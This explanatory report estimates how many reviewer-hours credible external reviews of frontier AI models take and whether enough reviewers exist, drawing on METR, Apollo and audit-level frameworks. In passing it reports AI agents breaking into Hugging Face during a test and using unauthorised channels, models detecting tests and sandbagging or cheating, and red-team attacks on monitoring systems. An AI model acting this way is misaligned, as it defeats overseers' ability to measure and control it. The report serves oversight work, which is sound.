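# How many reviewer-hours a frontier AI model needs, and whether enough reviewers exist

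## What is being estimated

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities are at or near the best yet achieved. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a model as frontier as long as its scores on a broad set of capability tests are no more than a year behind the leading model's. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are familiar examples.

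The companies that build frontier AI models test them before release and publish some of the results. An *external review* is an examination of a model, or of its developer's safety claims and practices, by people the developer does not employ. Each review takes skilled people's time, and new models now come out every few weeks. Whether enough reviewers exist can be estimated with arithmetic, although most of the inputs have no official figure.

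Outside reviewers are involved partly because developers cannot publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the usual reasons: some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A few outsiders can review this material in confidence and publish their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues add two reasons for not relying only on the company's own testers: developers cannot foresee every risk in what they build, and they have a commercial interest in judging their own models safe enough to sell. Brundage and colleagues also cite tests by the British and American governments that found problems that developers fixed before release.

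### Who reviews, and what a review can establish

The best-known reviewers are small non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which the former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes founded in 2022, gives AI systems long, difficult tasks to find out what they can complete without human help, according to Business Standard. The tasks include writing software, finding security holes and doing AI research. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists METR, Apollo Research and Transluce among a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits.

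Governments run their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under their earlier names, the two jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision. They doubt that governments could do most of the work, because governments struggle to hire and keep specialists and to match the industry's pace.

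Private companies do some of the work too. XBOW, a security firm, tests unreleased models for several developers, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, has begun working with Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's (2025) survey of developers, OpenAI named both government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers of its o3 model. The hours for one model are therefore often the sum of several organisations' hours.

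What a review should establish depends on who wants to know. A customer, an investor or an insurer wants to know whether the developer's safety claims are true, and a regulator wants to know whether the developer follows the rules. An Illinois law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The developer itself mostly wants to learn what its own staff missed while it can still act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers an approach that suits all of these parties. The developer states its safety claims, and the reviewer tries to verify or falsify each one.

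Reviewers cannot stop a release. Albert Ziegler, who leads AI work at XBOW, told CNBC that his team can record a risk the developer overlooked and force an informed decision, but that the company still makes the decision (relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026). In the same report, Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar, contrasted this with bank examiners, who can order a bank to drop a line of business. An external review of an AI model produces evidence, which is useful only if it reaches somebody before the decision.

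Reviews differ enormously in scope, and an hours estimate has to keep the sizes apart.

- A *narrow review* answers one question about one model, system or report. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has been doing one on the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. METR lists another, in which one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents.
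- A *full review* covers one model across all its main risk areas, with the security and governance checks that support it. For a sense of the breadth, OpenAI says that outside tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous work, scheming, deception, evasion of oversight, the planning of laboratory experiments and offensive hacking. Those are tests of the model alone. Brundage and colleagues would add the company's information security, its internal use of models and the way it makes safety decisions, and they wrote that auditing on that scale did not yet exist at the end of 2025.
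- An *embedded assessment* puts an outside team inside the developer for weeks or months with access to internal material. Its scope can be narrow or wide.

Reviewers also have more to review than public releases. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model, shortly before launch, misses two sources of danger. Some of the worst risks may arise during *internal deployment*, when the company itself uses a model, often long before the public can. Others depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs. Developers also make *variants* of already reviewed models through further training, changed safeguards or new tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make parts of a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

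This became pressing in autumn 2026, when demand for reviewers jumped within about two months. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to seat independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly followed. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking every frontier company to do the same and to take in several evaluation organisations rather than one. Large AI companies then pledged, in a voluntary White House accord, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic gave desks to six METR employees in October, and OpenAI named four assessor organisations in November. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* call OpenAI's terms far narrower than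 Altman's promise. METR had around 35 employees that summer, and Barnes was already saying that she had the money to hire more people but could not find them.

### The calculation

The unit is the *reviewer-hour*, one hour of work on a review by a person qualified to do it. Computer time does not count, so a test that runs unattended overnight adds no reviewer-hours. Where a source gives staff and months, this report by convention counts one full-time reviewer for one month (a *person-month*) as 150 hours. That is 1,800 hours a year, or 45 weeks of 40 hours, though people may well work more as a launch date approaches.

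On the demand side, sort everything that needs a review into classes (new models, variants, internal deployments and so on), multiply the number in each class by the hours that one of them takes, and add up:

> hours needed per year = Σ over classes (number of things in the class × hours for each)

On the supply side:

> hours available per year = staff × technical share × share of their time spent on reviews × 1,800

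The technical share excludes people who keep the organisation running but do not review anything. The time share accounts for reviewers' other work. For example, METR's 2026 publications include reviews, research on agents that conceal misbehaviour, testimony to the US Senate and a notice about its own security incidents.

The *coverage ratio* is the second quantity divided by the first:

> coverage ratio = hours available ÷ hours needed

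Below 1, reviewers have to skip some reviews, cut them short or finish them late.

All the numbers in this example are invented. In one year, developers deploy ten new frontier models, and each gets a full review of 2,000 hours. They also release 30 variants, which take 200 hours each to review, and start ten internal deployments, which each need a separate review of 400 hours.

> 10 × 2,000 + 30 × 200 + 10 × 400 = 20,000 + 6,000 + 4,000 = 30,000 hours needed

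All the reviewing organisations together employ 50 people. Of these, 60% do technical work, and they spend half their time on reviews.

> 50 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1,800 = 27,000 hours available

The coverage ratio is 27,000 ÷ 30,000, or 0.9. The missing 3,000 hours would cover one and a half full reviews, or half of the year's variant checks.

For the same proportional change, the supply inputs affect the ratio most. They multiply each other, so doubling the staff doubles the ratio to 1.8, and halving the time share halves it to 0.45. A demand input affects the ratio less because it changes only its own part of the demand sum. Doubling the hours for a full review lowers the ratio to 0.54, and doubling the hours for a variant lowers it only to 0.75.

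Some inputs are better known than others. An organisation's headcount can be found to within a few people. The hours for a full review are much less certain, and would remain somewhat uncertain even with perfect records, because they depend on how sure the reader wants to be. Brundage and colleagues describe four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, which they consider not yet feasible, auditors could rule out that the company is materially deceiving them. Higher levels generally take more time, because auditors directly check what they would otherwise have assumed. A range of a factor of five in either direction is therefore reasonable for the review hours.

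The table changes one input at a time and holds the others at their central values. The ranges, like the other figures, are invented, and the input hardest to estimate has the widest range.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Ratio at low value | Ratio at high value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours per full review | 400 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.25 |
| New models per year | 5 | 10 | 20 | 1.35 | 0.54 |
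| Variants per year | 10 | 30 | 90 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| Staff | 40 | 50 | 60 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| Technical share | 50% | 60% | 80% | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Share of time on reviews | 25% | 50% | 75% | 0.45 | 1.35 |

The ratio of available to needed reviewer time depends most on how many hours a full review takes. Varying that assumption changes the ratio almost eightfold, from a comfortable surplus to a quarter of what is needed. The share of their time that reviewers spend on reviews has the next largest effect, changing the ratio threefold.

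The estimate also depends on what gets a full review, which is not in the table because it is a rule rather than a number. If a regulator decided that a variant needs the same 2,000 hours as a new model, the 30 variants would take 60,000 hours instead of 6,000. The total would rise to 84,000 hours and the ratio would drop to 0.32, with no change in the reviewers or releases.

The formula also pools reviewers who cannot substitute for each other. If each of the ten full reviews includes 300 hours of biology, and biologists supply 1,350 of the 27,000 available hours (invented numbers again), biology has a coverage ratio of 0.45 even though the overall ratio is 0.9. Spare hours from a hacking specialist cannot fill that gap. Independence requirements reduce the supply further. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent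 chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team inside Anthropic is kept separate even from METR colleagues on other projects with the company. Those colleagues cannot simply fill in during a busy week. An overall ratio is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well supply covers need.

### Hours and weeks

Ten people working for one week and one person working for ten weeks both put in about 350 reviewer-hours. If the developer plans to launch in two weeks, only the team of ten finishes in time to affect the launch.

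The difference is greater for larger reviews. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI will occupy six people for four months, or 24 person-months if all six work full-time. One person could supply the same hours in two years, but by then the models under review would almost certainly no longer be at the frontier under the one-year definition.

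Adding people shortens a review only up to a point. Each newcomer has to learn the developer's systems, and some steps have to follow others. Reviewers cannot interpret a test before it has run, and the company cannot check a draft for confidential material before somebody has written it. Waiting for access or for answers from the company's engineers can add weeks to a review but very few reviewer-hours. Reviewers also often do not control the schedule. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. If a review took 200 hours because the developer allowed two weeks, that is poor evidence that 200 hours were enough.

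A yearly ratio also averages over busy and quiet months. In the invented example, reviewers supply 2,250 hours in an average month. If three new models arrive in the same month, their full reviews need 6,000 hours and take nearly three months to finish, even if the reviewers do nothing else. Enough extra staff to raise the yearly ratio to 1.2 would shorten that to two months.

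## A task-by-task estimate for one credible review

The invented example above assumed that a full review takes 2,000 hours, and the coverage ratio depends on this input more than any other. Replacing that figure requires deciding what a review should establish, listing the tasks involved, and estimating how many people each task needs and for how long.

### What makes a review credible

A review is credible if someone unwilling to take the developer's word can rely on its conclusion. That depends on the reviewer's independence and access, the range of risks covered, and whether the reviewer has time to investigate unexpected results.

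To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no shares in the company they audit, and fees not to depend on the result. They doubt that this is enough, because a reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to go easy on the client. In other fields, a client that provides more than about 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees counts as a threat to independence, and AI auditors would struggle to stay under that limit because they have so few clients. Independence itself adds few hours, but an independent reviewer has to repeat at least some of the developer's testing instead of just adopting the results.

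Access affects the hours more directly. A reviewer with *black-box* access sends prompts to a model and reads its responses. *White-box* access lets the reviewer examine the model's internal workings, and *grey-box* access is somewhere in between. Reviewers may also get internal risk assessments, interviews with staff, and versions of the model without its safeguards. This extra access improves their conclusions but adds hours of reading, testing and interviewing.

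Brundage and colleagues list a wide range of risks, including deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction. They also explain that an audit can be right about a well-controlled flagship product and still mislead if an internal tool with broader permissions is not well controlled. The estimate should therefore include security and governance tasks even for a single model.

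Some problems only become apparent partway through a review, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they go. They need hours beyond those planned for the original tests to do this. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says that reviewers save time by seldom re-running all of a developer's tests. They mostly repeat those with results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a danger threshold. A credible review needs some reading of test designs and some re-running because, as the Forum points out, different checks catch different faults. A reviewer who reads the design of a biology test can notice that it measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon, but will not notice a bug in the scoring code, which re-running the test can expose.

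### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels turn these conditions into a scale. The dollar figures are the paper's estimates, given "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Main access | What auditors can find | What they would still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; selected documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in documentation | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
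| 2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access; any process or decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
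| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Level 2 is the lowest level that fits the description of credible above, because level 1 relies so heavily on what the company says. A level 1 audit might typically conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, auditors could report that they reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure, though they still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected level 2 to become feasible in the first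 half of that year, and levels 3 and 4 in 2027 at the earliest.

The paper gives durations but no team sizes, only descriptions such as "small team" for level 1 and an accredited organisation with specialist subcontractors for level 2. Durations alone do not narrow the hours much. A level 1 review that fits the description could take 315 hours (three people for three weeks) or 2,250 hours (five people for three months).

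### Adding up the tasks

The most detailed public estimate by task comes from Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*. They sent a worksheet to people with experience of auditing advanced AI, asking how many full-time staff and weeks each part of an audit would take. Eleven people answered: three from AI companies, three from government teams that audit AI, two academics, and three from non-profits that audit AI. Each estimate covers one new model or one major update, such as the step from Claude 2 to Claude 3.

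Each task has two estimates, one for practice in the first half of 2024 and one for "1-3 years" later if the risks turn out to be high. The later period runs roughly from mid-2025 to mid-2027, so it includes the present. Each range is meant as an 80% interval, with a 10% chance that the true figure is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher.

The table below reproduces the later, high-risk estimates, with some small rows merged. A person-month again counts as 150 hours, and a person-week counts as 35.

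| Task | People and time | Low (hours) | High (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governance: quality management | 1–3 people, 2–8 weeks | 70 | 840 |
| Governance: risk management | 1–2 people, 1–4 weeks | 35 | 280 |
| Governance: judging and coordination | 1 person, 1–2 weeks; 0.5–1 person, 2–4 weeks | 70 | 210 |
| Training data: documentation and copyright | 1 person, 1–4 months | 150 | 600 |
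| Training data: bias, privacy and similar checks | 1 person, 1–4 months | 150 | 600 |
| Training data: judging and coordination | 1 person, 1–2 weeks; 0.5–1 person, 1 month | 110 | 220 |
| Model: technical documentation | 1–2 people, 1 month | 150 | 300 |
| Model: standard benchmarks | 3–8 people, 1 week | 105 | 280 |
| Model: expert red-teaming | 10–100 people, 1 month | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Model: eliciting abilities and tendencies | 10–100 people, 1 month | 1,500 | 15,000 |
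| Model: studies of human interaction | 10–100 people, 1 month | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Model: effects on society | 10–100 people, 1 month | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| Model: judging the evidence | 3–20 people, 1 month | 450 | 3,000 |
| Model: project management | 2–5 people, 1 month | 300 | 750 |
| Cybersecurity: tests | 2–5 people, 1 month | 300 | 750 |
| Cybersecurity: judging and coordination | 1–3 people and 0.5–1 person, 1 month | 225 | 600 |
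| **Total** | | **8,115** | **68,430** |

That is 54 to 456 person-months for one model. The total excludes one small task, updating documents after the audit, which is the developer's job. Some of the documentation work in the table is arguably the developer's job too, but removing all of it would lower the total only to about 7,700 to 66,400 hours.

Four testing tasks account for 74% of the hours in the low estimate and 88% in the high one. The first is expert red-teaming, in which specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons search the model at length for dangerous abilities. The second is eliciting abilities and tendencies, for which engineers build tools around the model and test, for example, whether it can copy itself to other computers or deceive its users. The third is studying human interaction, through behavioural experiments on people who use the model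 and monitoring of real use. The fourth is studying effects on society, which includes pilot studies and simulations. The other tasks in the table total 2,100 to 8,400 hours, so the overall total depends mostly on whether these four tasks need 10 people each or 100.

There is reason to doubt the figure of 100, because the same worksheet estimates that in early 2024 studies of human interaction used fewer than five people and studies of effects on society used one to five. The higher figures are the experts' view of what would be needed in a high-risk world, and nobody had run an audit on that scale. The four tasks would occupy 400 testers in the same month at the high end and 40 at the low end. Even 40 is more than METR's entire staff in the summer of 2026.

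In the paper's main text, Stein and colleagues write that some audits may take up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat. At that rate, one hundred people would be enough for about eight threats, and ten people for one. If the respondents reasoned this way (the paper does not say so), much of the range reflects how many threats a review covers, and only part reflects uncertainty about how long the work takes.

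Stein and colleagues call their staffing estimates for public bodies "only a first, simplistic estimate", and the same caution applies here. The sample is small, at eleven people, and the appendix describes their answers in general terms without giving a rule for combining them into one range. The respondents also stressed that the time depends on how ready the testing infrastructure is, how new the ability being tested is, and how thorough the review is.

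### Why adding the ends exaggerates the range

Each row is an 80% interval, but a total of such intervals, like the 8,115 to 68,430 hours here, usually is not. Suppose the four big testing tasks are unrelated, so that underestimating one doesn't make underestimating the others more likely. The chance that all four come in at or below their low ends is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. It is much more likely that some take more hours than expected and others fewer, so that the errors partly cancel.

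To see how much they cancel, one has to assume a shape for the uncertainty within each range. A *lognormal* distribution is a reasonable choice for a quantity that cannot be negative and might be off by a factor of several. Its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve, so that needing twice the central estimate is as likely as needing half of it. For an 80% interval from 10 to 100 people:

> median = √(10 × 100) ≈ 32
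>
> σ = ln(100 ÷ 10) ÷ (2 × 1.28) ≈ 0.90
>
> mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 32 × 1.50 ≈ 47

Here σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, and 1.28 is the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve to its 90th percentile. Half of all cases need fewer than 32 people. The mean is higher because the largest cases need many more people than that. The mean is the right figure for planning a year's work, since the expected total for ten reviews is ten times the mean for one. The midpoint of the range, 55, is too high to use as either the median or the mean.

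With this shape for every row, the whole table has a mean of about 33,000 hours, of which 28,000 come from the four testing tasks. The mean is the same whether or not the errors are related, but the width of the range is not:

| How the errors relate | 10th percentile (hours) | Mean (hours) | 90th percentile (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All rise and fall together | 8,100 | 33,000 | 68,400 |
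| Unrelated to each other | about 19,000 | 33,000 | about 52,000 |

Adding the low ends and the high ends is therefore correct only if the errors are fully correlated across tasks. They are probably correlated to some extent, because the number of threats, the reviewers' idea of thoroughness and the state of the testing software each affect several tasks. But the difficulty of recruiting people for a behavioural experiment has little to do with the difficulty of eliciting hacking skills from a model. The true range should lie between the two rows of the table, probably nearer the wider one, because every source of uncertainty the respondents named is shared across tasks.

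### What has changed since 2024

Several tasks now take more work. The worksheet's standard benchmarks include SuperGLUE and BIG-Bench, question sets from an earlier generation of models. AI agents now work on their own for hours, and testing them requires longer and more varied tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI systems now also typically detect when they are being tested, can choose to behave better, and do so. METR is considering highly realistic simulations as a remedy, but does not know whether it can build them. Its staff also have to check whether a model cheated or deliberately underperformed, which was barely an issue in 2024.

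The scope of review has also widened. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced periodic assessments of each AI company as a whole, covering the risk of losing control of its systems. Earlier work had focused on one model at a time. Governance was a small part of the 2024 worksheet, at no more than 1,330 hours. Reviewing how a company uses its models internally and who can overrule a safety decision could well take more.

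Reviewers now have better access, which can save time they used to spend waiting and negotiating. According to MINT Research, access to non-public information is becoming a legal obligation. But better access also gives reviewers more to examine, so the net effect on hours is unclear.

### A narrower estimate, and a check against costs

The 33,000-hour mean is for an ambitious review that includes experiments on users and research into effects on society. Much of that research would apply to several models. For example, a study of how people become emotionally dependent on chatbots does not have to start again with each release.

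A leaner full review could cover four threats: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, autonomous AI research, and deception. Six to twelve people would work on each for a month. Stein and colleagues mention a dozen people, but the lower figure of six and the choice of threats are assumptions.

> testing: 4 threats × 6 to 12 people × 150 hours = 3,600 to 7,200 hours
>
> all other tasks in the worksheet, at their means: about 4,900 hours
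>
> total: about 8,500 to 12,000 hours

The cost estimates for the assurance levels provide a rough check from a different direction. Stein and colleagues looked up average salaries for deep-learning engineers in two databases and found $150,000 and $182,000. Doubling the salary to cover benefits, management and equipment is a guess, and gives about $170 to $200 per hour. At $200:

> level 1: $300,000 to $600,000 ÷ $200 = 1,500 to 3,000 hours
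>
> level 2: $1 million or more ÷ $200 = 5,000 hours or more

If specialists charge $400 an hour, which is plausible for good security testers, all of these figures halve. Any spending on computing power would lower them further. The level 2 figure is also only a minimum, and it comes from people who want such audits to become common. One of them, Miles Brundage, leads AVERI, an auditing institute that launched in January 2026, according to MINT Research. Still, neither method supports an estimate of a few hundred hours for a credible full review. On this evidence, a reasonable estimate is 5,000 to 12,000 hours, or 33,000 for the more ambitious version.

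### Building the tests

These figures leave out most of the work of creating the tests, which has to be added. Stein and colleagues divide an audit into three stages: developing the methods, collecting evidence and judging it. Their worksheet has rows for collecting, judging and coordinating, but none for developing methods. Some respondents may have counted set-up time anyway, since they mentioned how much it varies.

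The difference matters because a reviewer can use the same test on many models. Writing the test is a *fixed* cost, and applying it to one more model is a *marginal* cost:

> hours per model = fixed hours ÷ number of models tested + marginal hours

METR's collection of tasks for AI agents gives an idea of the fixed hours. METR judges how hard a task is by paying skilled people to attempt it and recording how long they take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 800 such attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. The collection had 170 tasks, ranging from one-second decisions to projects of up to 30 hours. The researchers estimated the time for 21 of the tasks rather than measuring it.

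Only successful attempts count towards a task's length. In the two sets with the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so nearly half produced no usable time. The 2,529 hours cover only the timing and exclude the time spent designing the tasks, writing the scoring code and looking for loopholes.

Kwa and colleagues measured 16 models with these tasks, or 158 hours of human timing per model. By January 2026 METR had results for 33 models, which spread the same timing more thinly, at 77 hours each. Running the tasks mostly takes computer time. Each model made about eight attempts at each task, or roughly 1,360 in all. If a reviewer reads one attempt in twenty for half an hour each, that adds 34 hours per model.

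Suppose that designing and checking the tasks took as long as the timing, bringing the fixed total to about 5,000 hours, and that each new model takes another 300 hours of set-up, reading and reporting. Both numbers are invented. An organisation that tests only two models averages 2,800 hours per model. The average drops to 800 hours with ten models and about 450 with 33. A newcomer therefore needs far more hours for its first review than an established organisation does for its next one.

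### Why the fixed cost comes back

Under the formula, testing would take less work each year if the same tests stayed useful as models improved. METR uses its tasks to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. This requires tasks that the model often fails. Once a model completes almost every task, METR can tell that it is capable but not where its abilities end, which is often what a safety review has to establish.

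METR had to make major fixes to its task collection within a year. Between March 2025 and January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a new total of 228. The revised and removed tasks generally had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model score without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which made the results for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the error range fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Even so, in its progress report for December to February, METR described the enlarged collection as "nearly saturated" and called for still longer tasks.

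Longer tasks cost more to time. Say METR wants three successful human attempts at each task, and half of all attempts fail, as they did in the earlier data. It then needs six attempts. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, the sums are:

> 30 tasks of 8 hours: 30 × 6 × 8 = 1,440 hours
>
> 30 tasks of 40 hours: 30 × 6 × 40 = 7,200 hours

The hours grow in proportion to the length of the tasks, and so to the abilities of the models. METR found that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 on the new collection, and every 196 days in its longer series, which starts in 2019. If test tasks had to lengthen at the same pace, timing the same number of them would take about 17 times as many hours after one year at the faster rate, and 3.6 times as many at the slower one.

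No organisation could sustain that for long. METR timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. This saves a lot of work but makes the results less certain, because human working times are hard to guess. For example, when Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors fixes to make in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

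Testing for high reliability also adds reviewer-hours. For some dangers, a reviewer wants to know what a model can do 99 times out of 100, not just half the time. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that this measurement needs a collection in which far fewer than 1% of the tasks are broken or unfair. In a collection of 228 tasks, 1% is about two tasks, so somebody has to check every task closely enough to be confident that almost none is faulty. METR also observes that most human projects that last months involve working with other people, whereas its own tasks are self-contained. Realistic tests of that length would need stand-ins for colleagues, customers or managers.

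Tests also become less useful once developers see them, because a model that has trained on the questions will do well regardless of its real abilities. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep or train on a reviewer's questions, and suggest putting identifiable markers in the tests so that reviewers can detect whether a model has trained on them. MINT Research reports that MLCommons, an industry group that runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, keeps reserve sets of prompts so that it can rotate them, which means someone has to write the extra prompts in advance. In a pilot, Google had one of its models tested on prompts that the company could not see. If that method works at scale, tests should stay useful longer and several reviewers could share them more safely.

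Sharing tools is the most obvious way to reduce the fixed hours. METR built its own testing software in 2023 but has since moved to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute, so it no longer has to maintain all of it alone. Switching also took some work, because METR had to run models on both systems to check that the scores agreed. Two of five models did significantly better on the old system.

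Reviewers could save time on governance and security in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining slow-changing matters, such as safety culture and incident response, once or twice a year rather than at every release. The governance and cybersecurity rows in the worksheet total 700 to 2,680 hours. For a developer that releases five new models a year, one examination a year would take 140 to 540 hours per model.

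Building tests can easily cancel this saving. If each of the four threats in the leaner review needs a test collection that takes 5,000 hours to build, and each collection works for ten models before newer ones become too capable for it, building the collections adds 2,000 hours to every review. If they last for only five models, it adds 4,000 hours, and the full review takes between 12,500 and 16,000 hours.

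## Hours spent in actual reviews

The estimate of 5,000 to 12,000 hours for a full review is based on a survey and some assumptions about staffing. This section checks it against reviews that people have carried out. None of the accounts below gives its total hours, but several give the number of people and the length of the review, so the total can be calculated at 35 hours per person per week. Where an account gives the length but not the team size, the calculation uses an assumed team size and the result is rough.

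### Short visits inside a developer

The smallest team on record is one METR employee, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system, or about 105 hours of full-time work. In a similar exercise that METR published in October 2026, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system, or about 210 hours between them. Neither figure includes planning or writing up. The testers found previously unknown vulnerabilities both times, but testing a monitoring system doesn't show what the models themselves can do, such as whether they could help design a weapon.

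The best-documented visit followed an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was putting through a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outsiders study how the agents had behaved. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They agreed on the work on 29 July and published on 26 August, so the hours lie somewhere between these two figures:

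> on site only: 3 people × 6 days × 7 hours = 126 hours
>
> full-time from agreement to publication: 3 people × 4 weeks × 35 hours = 420 hours

The original plan was for two days on site, or 42 hours. At that stage the investigators had about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they questioned in their first report how OpenAI had assembled the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more days. After they pointed out in their second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. METR writes that both return visits substantially deepened its understanding. The original plan therefore covered only a third of the days the investigators eventually spent on site, and they got the rest because OpenAI chose to offer it.

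Even 420 hours would have been far too few to read the evidence. The final set had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). Suppose that the average was only one million tokens, that a token is three-quarters of a word, and that a person reads 250 words a minute:

> 1,300 × 1,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 ≈ 65,000 hours

The investigators had AI agents do most of this reading, using about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators struggled to check. METR reports that the agents made errors and poor judgement calls that its staff did not catch for some time, and it expects that others remain.

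The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had added. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident. The review also covered a short period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page analysis of the week from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start, but almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise the company's infrastructure after 13 July.

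### Reviewing a developer's own report

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause particular kinds of catastrophe. METR published five reviews of these arguments between October 2025 and November 2026. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later disaster.

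METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the clearest timetable. Anthropic shared its non-public material with "a small team" at METR on 6 March 2026. The team sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and the finished text on 27 April. That is about seven and a half weeks for one section of one report. The team probably had other work as well. If it had two to four people who spent between a quarter and half of their time on the review, both of which are assumptions, the hours are:

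> low: 2 people × 7.4 weeks × 35 hours × 0.25 ≈ 130 hours
>
> high: 4 people × 7.4 weeks × 35 hours × 0.5 ≈ 520 hours

Most of the work was reading and correspondence. Anthropic's case rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR noticed that the lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", so the answers could not show that the risk was very low. It also learned from Anthropic that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question, although Anthropic had written that none of them thought the model met the threshold.

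METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it based this on evidence from outside the report. Some of that evidence came from its own measurements of Claude models, which it had not made for this review. The time spent on the review therefore understates the work behind METR's conclusion. METR did not review the report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, saying it lacks expertise in those fields and in cybersecurity.

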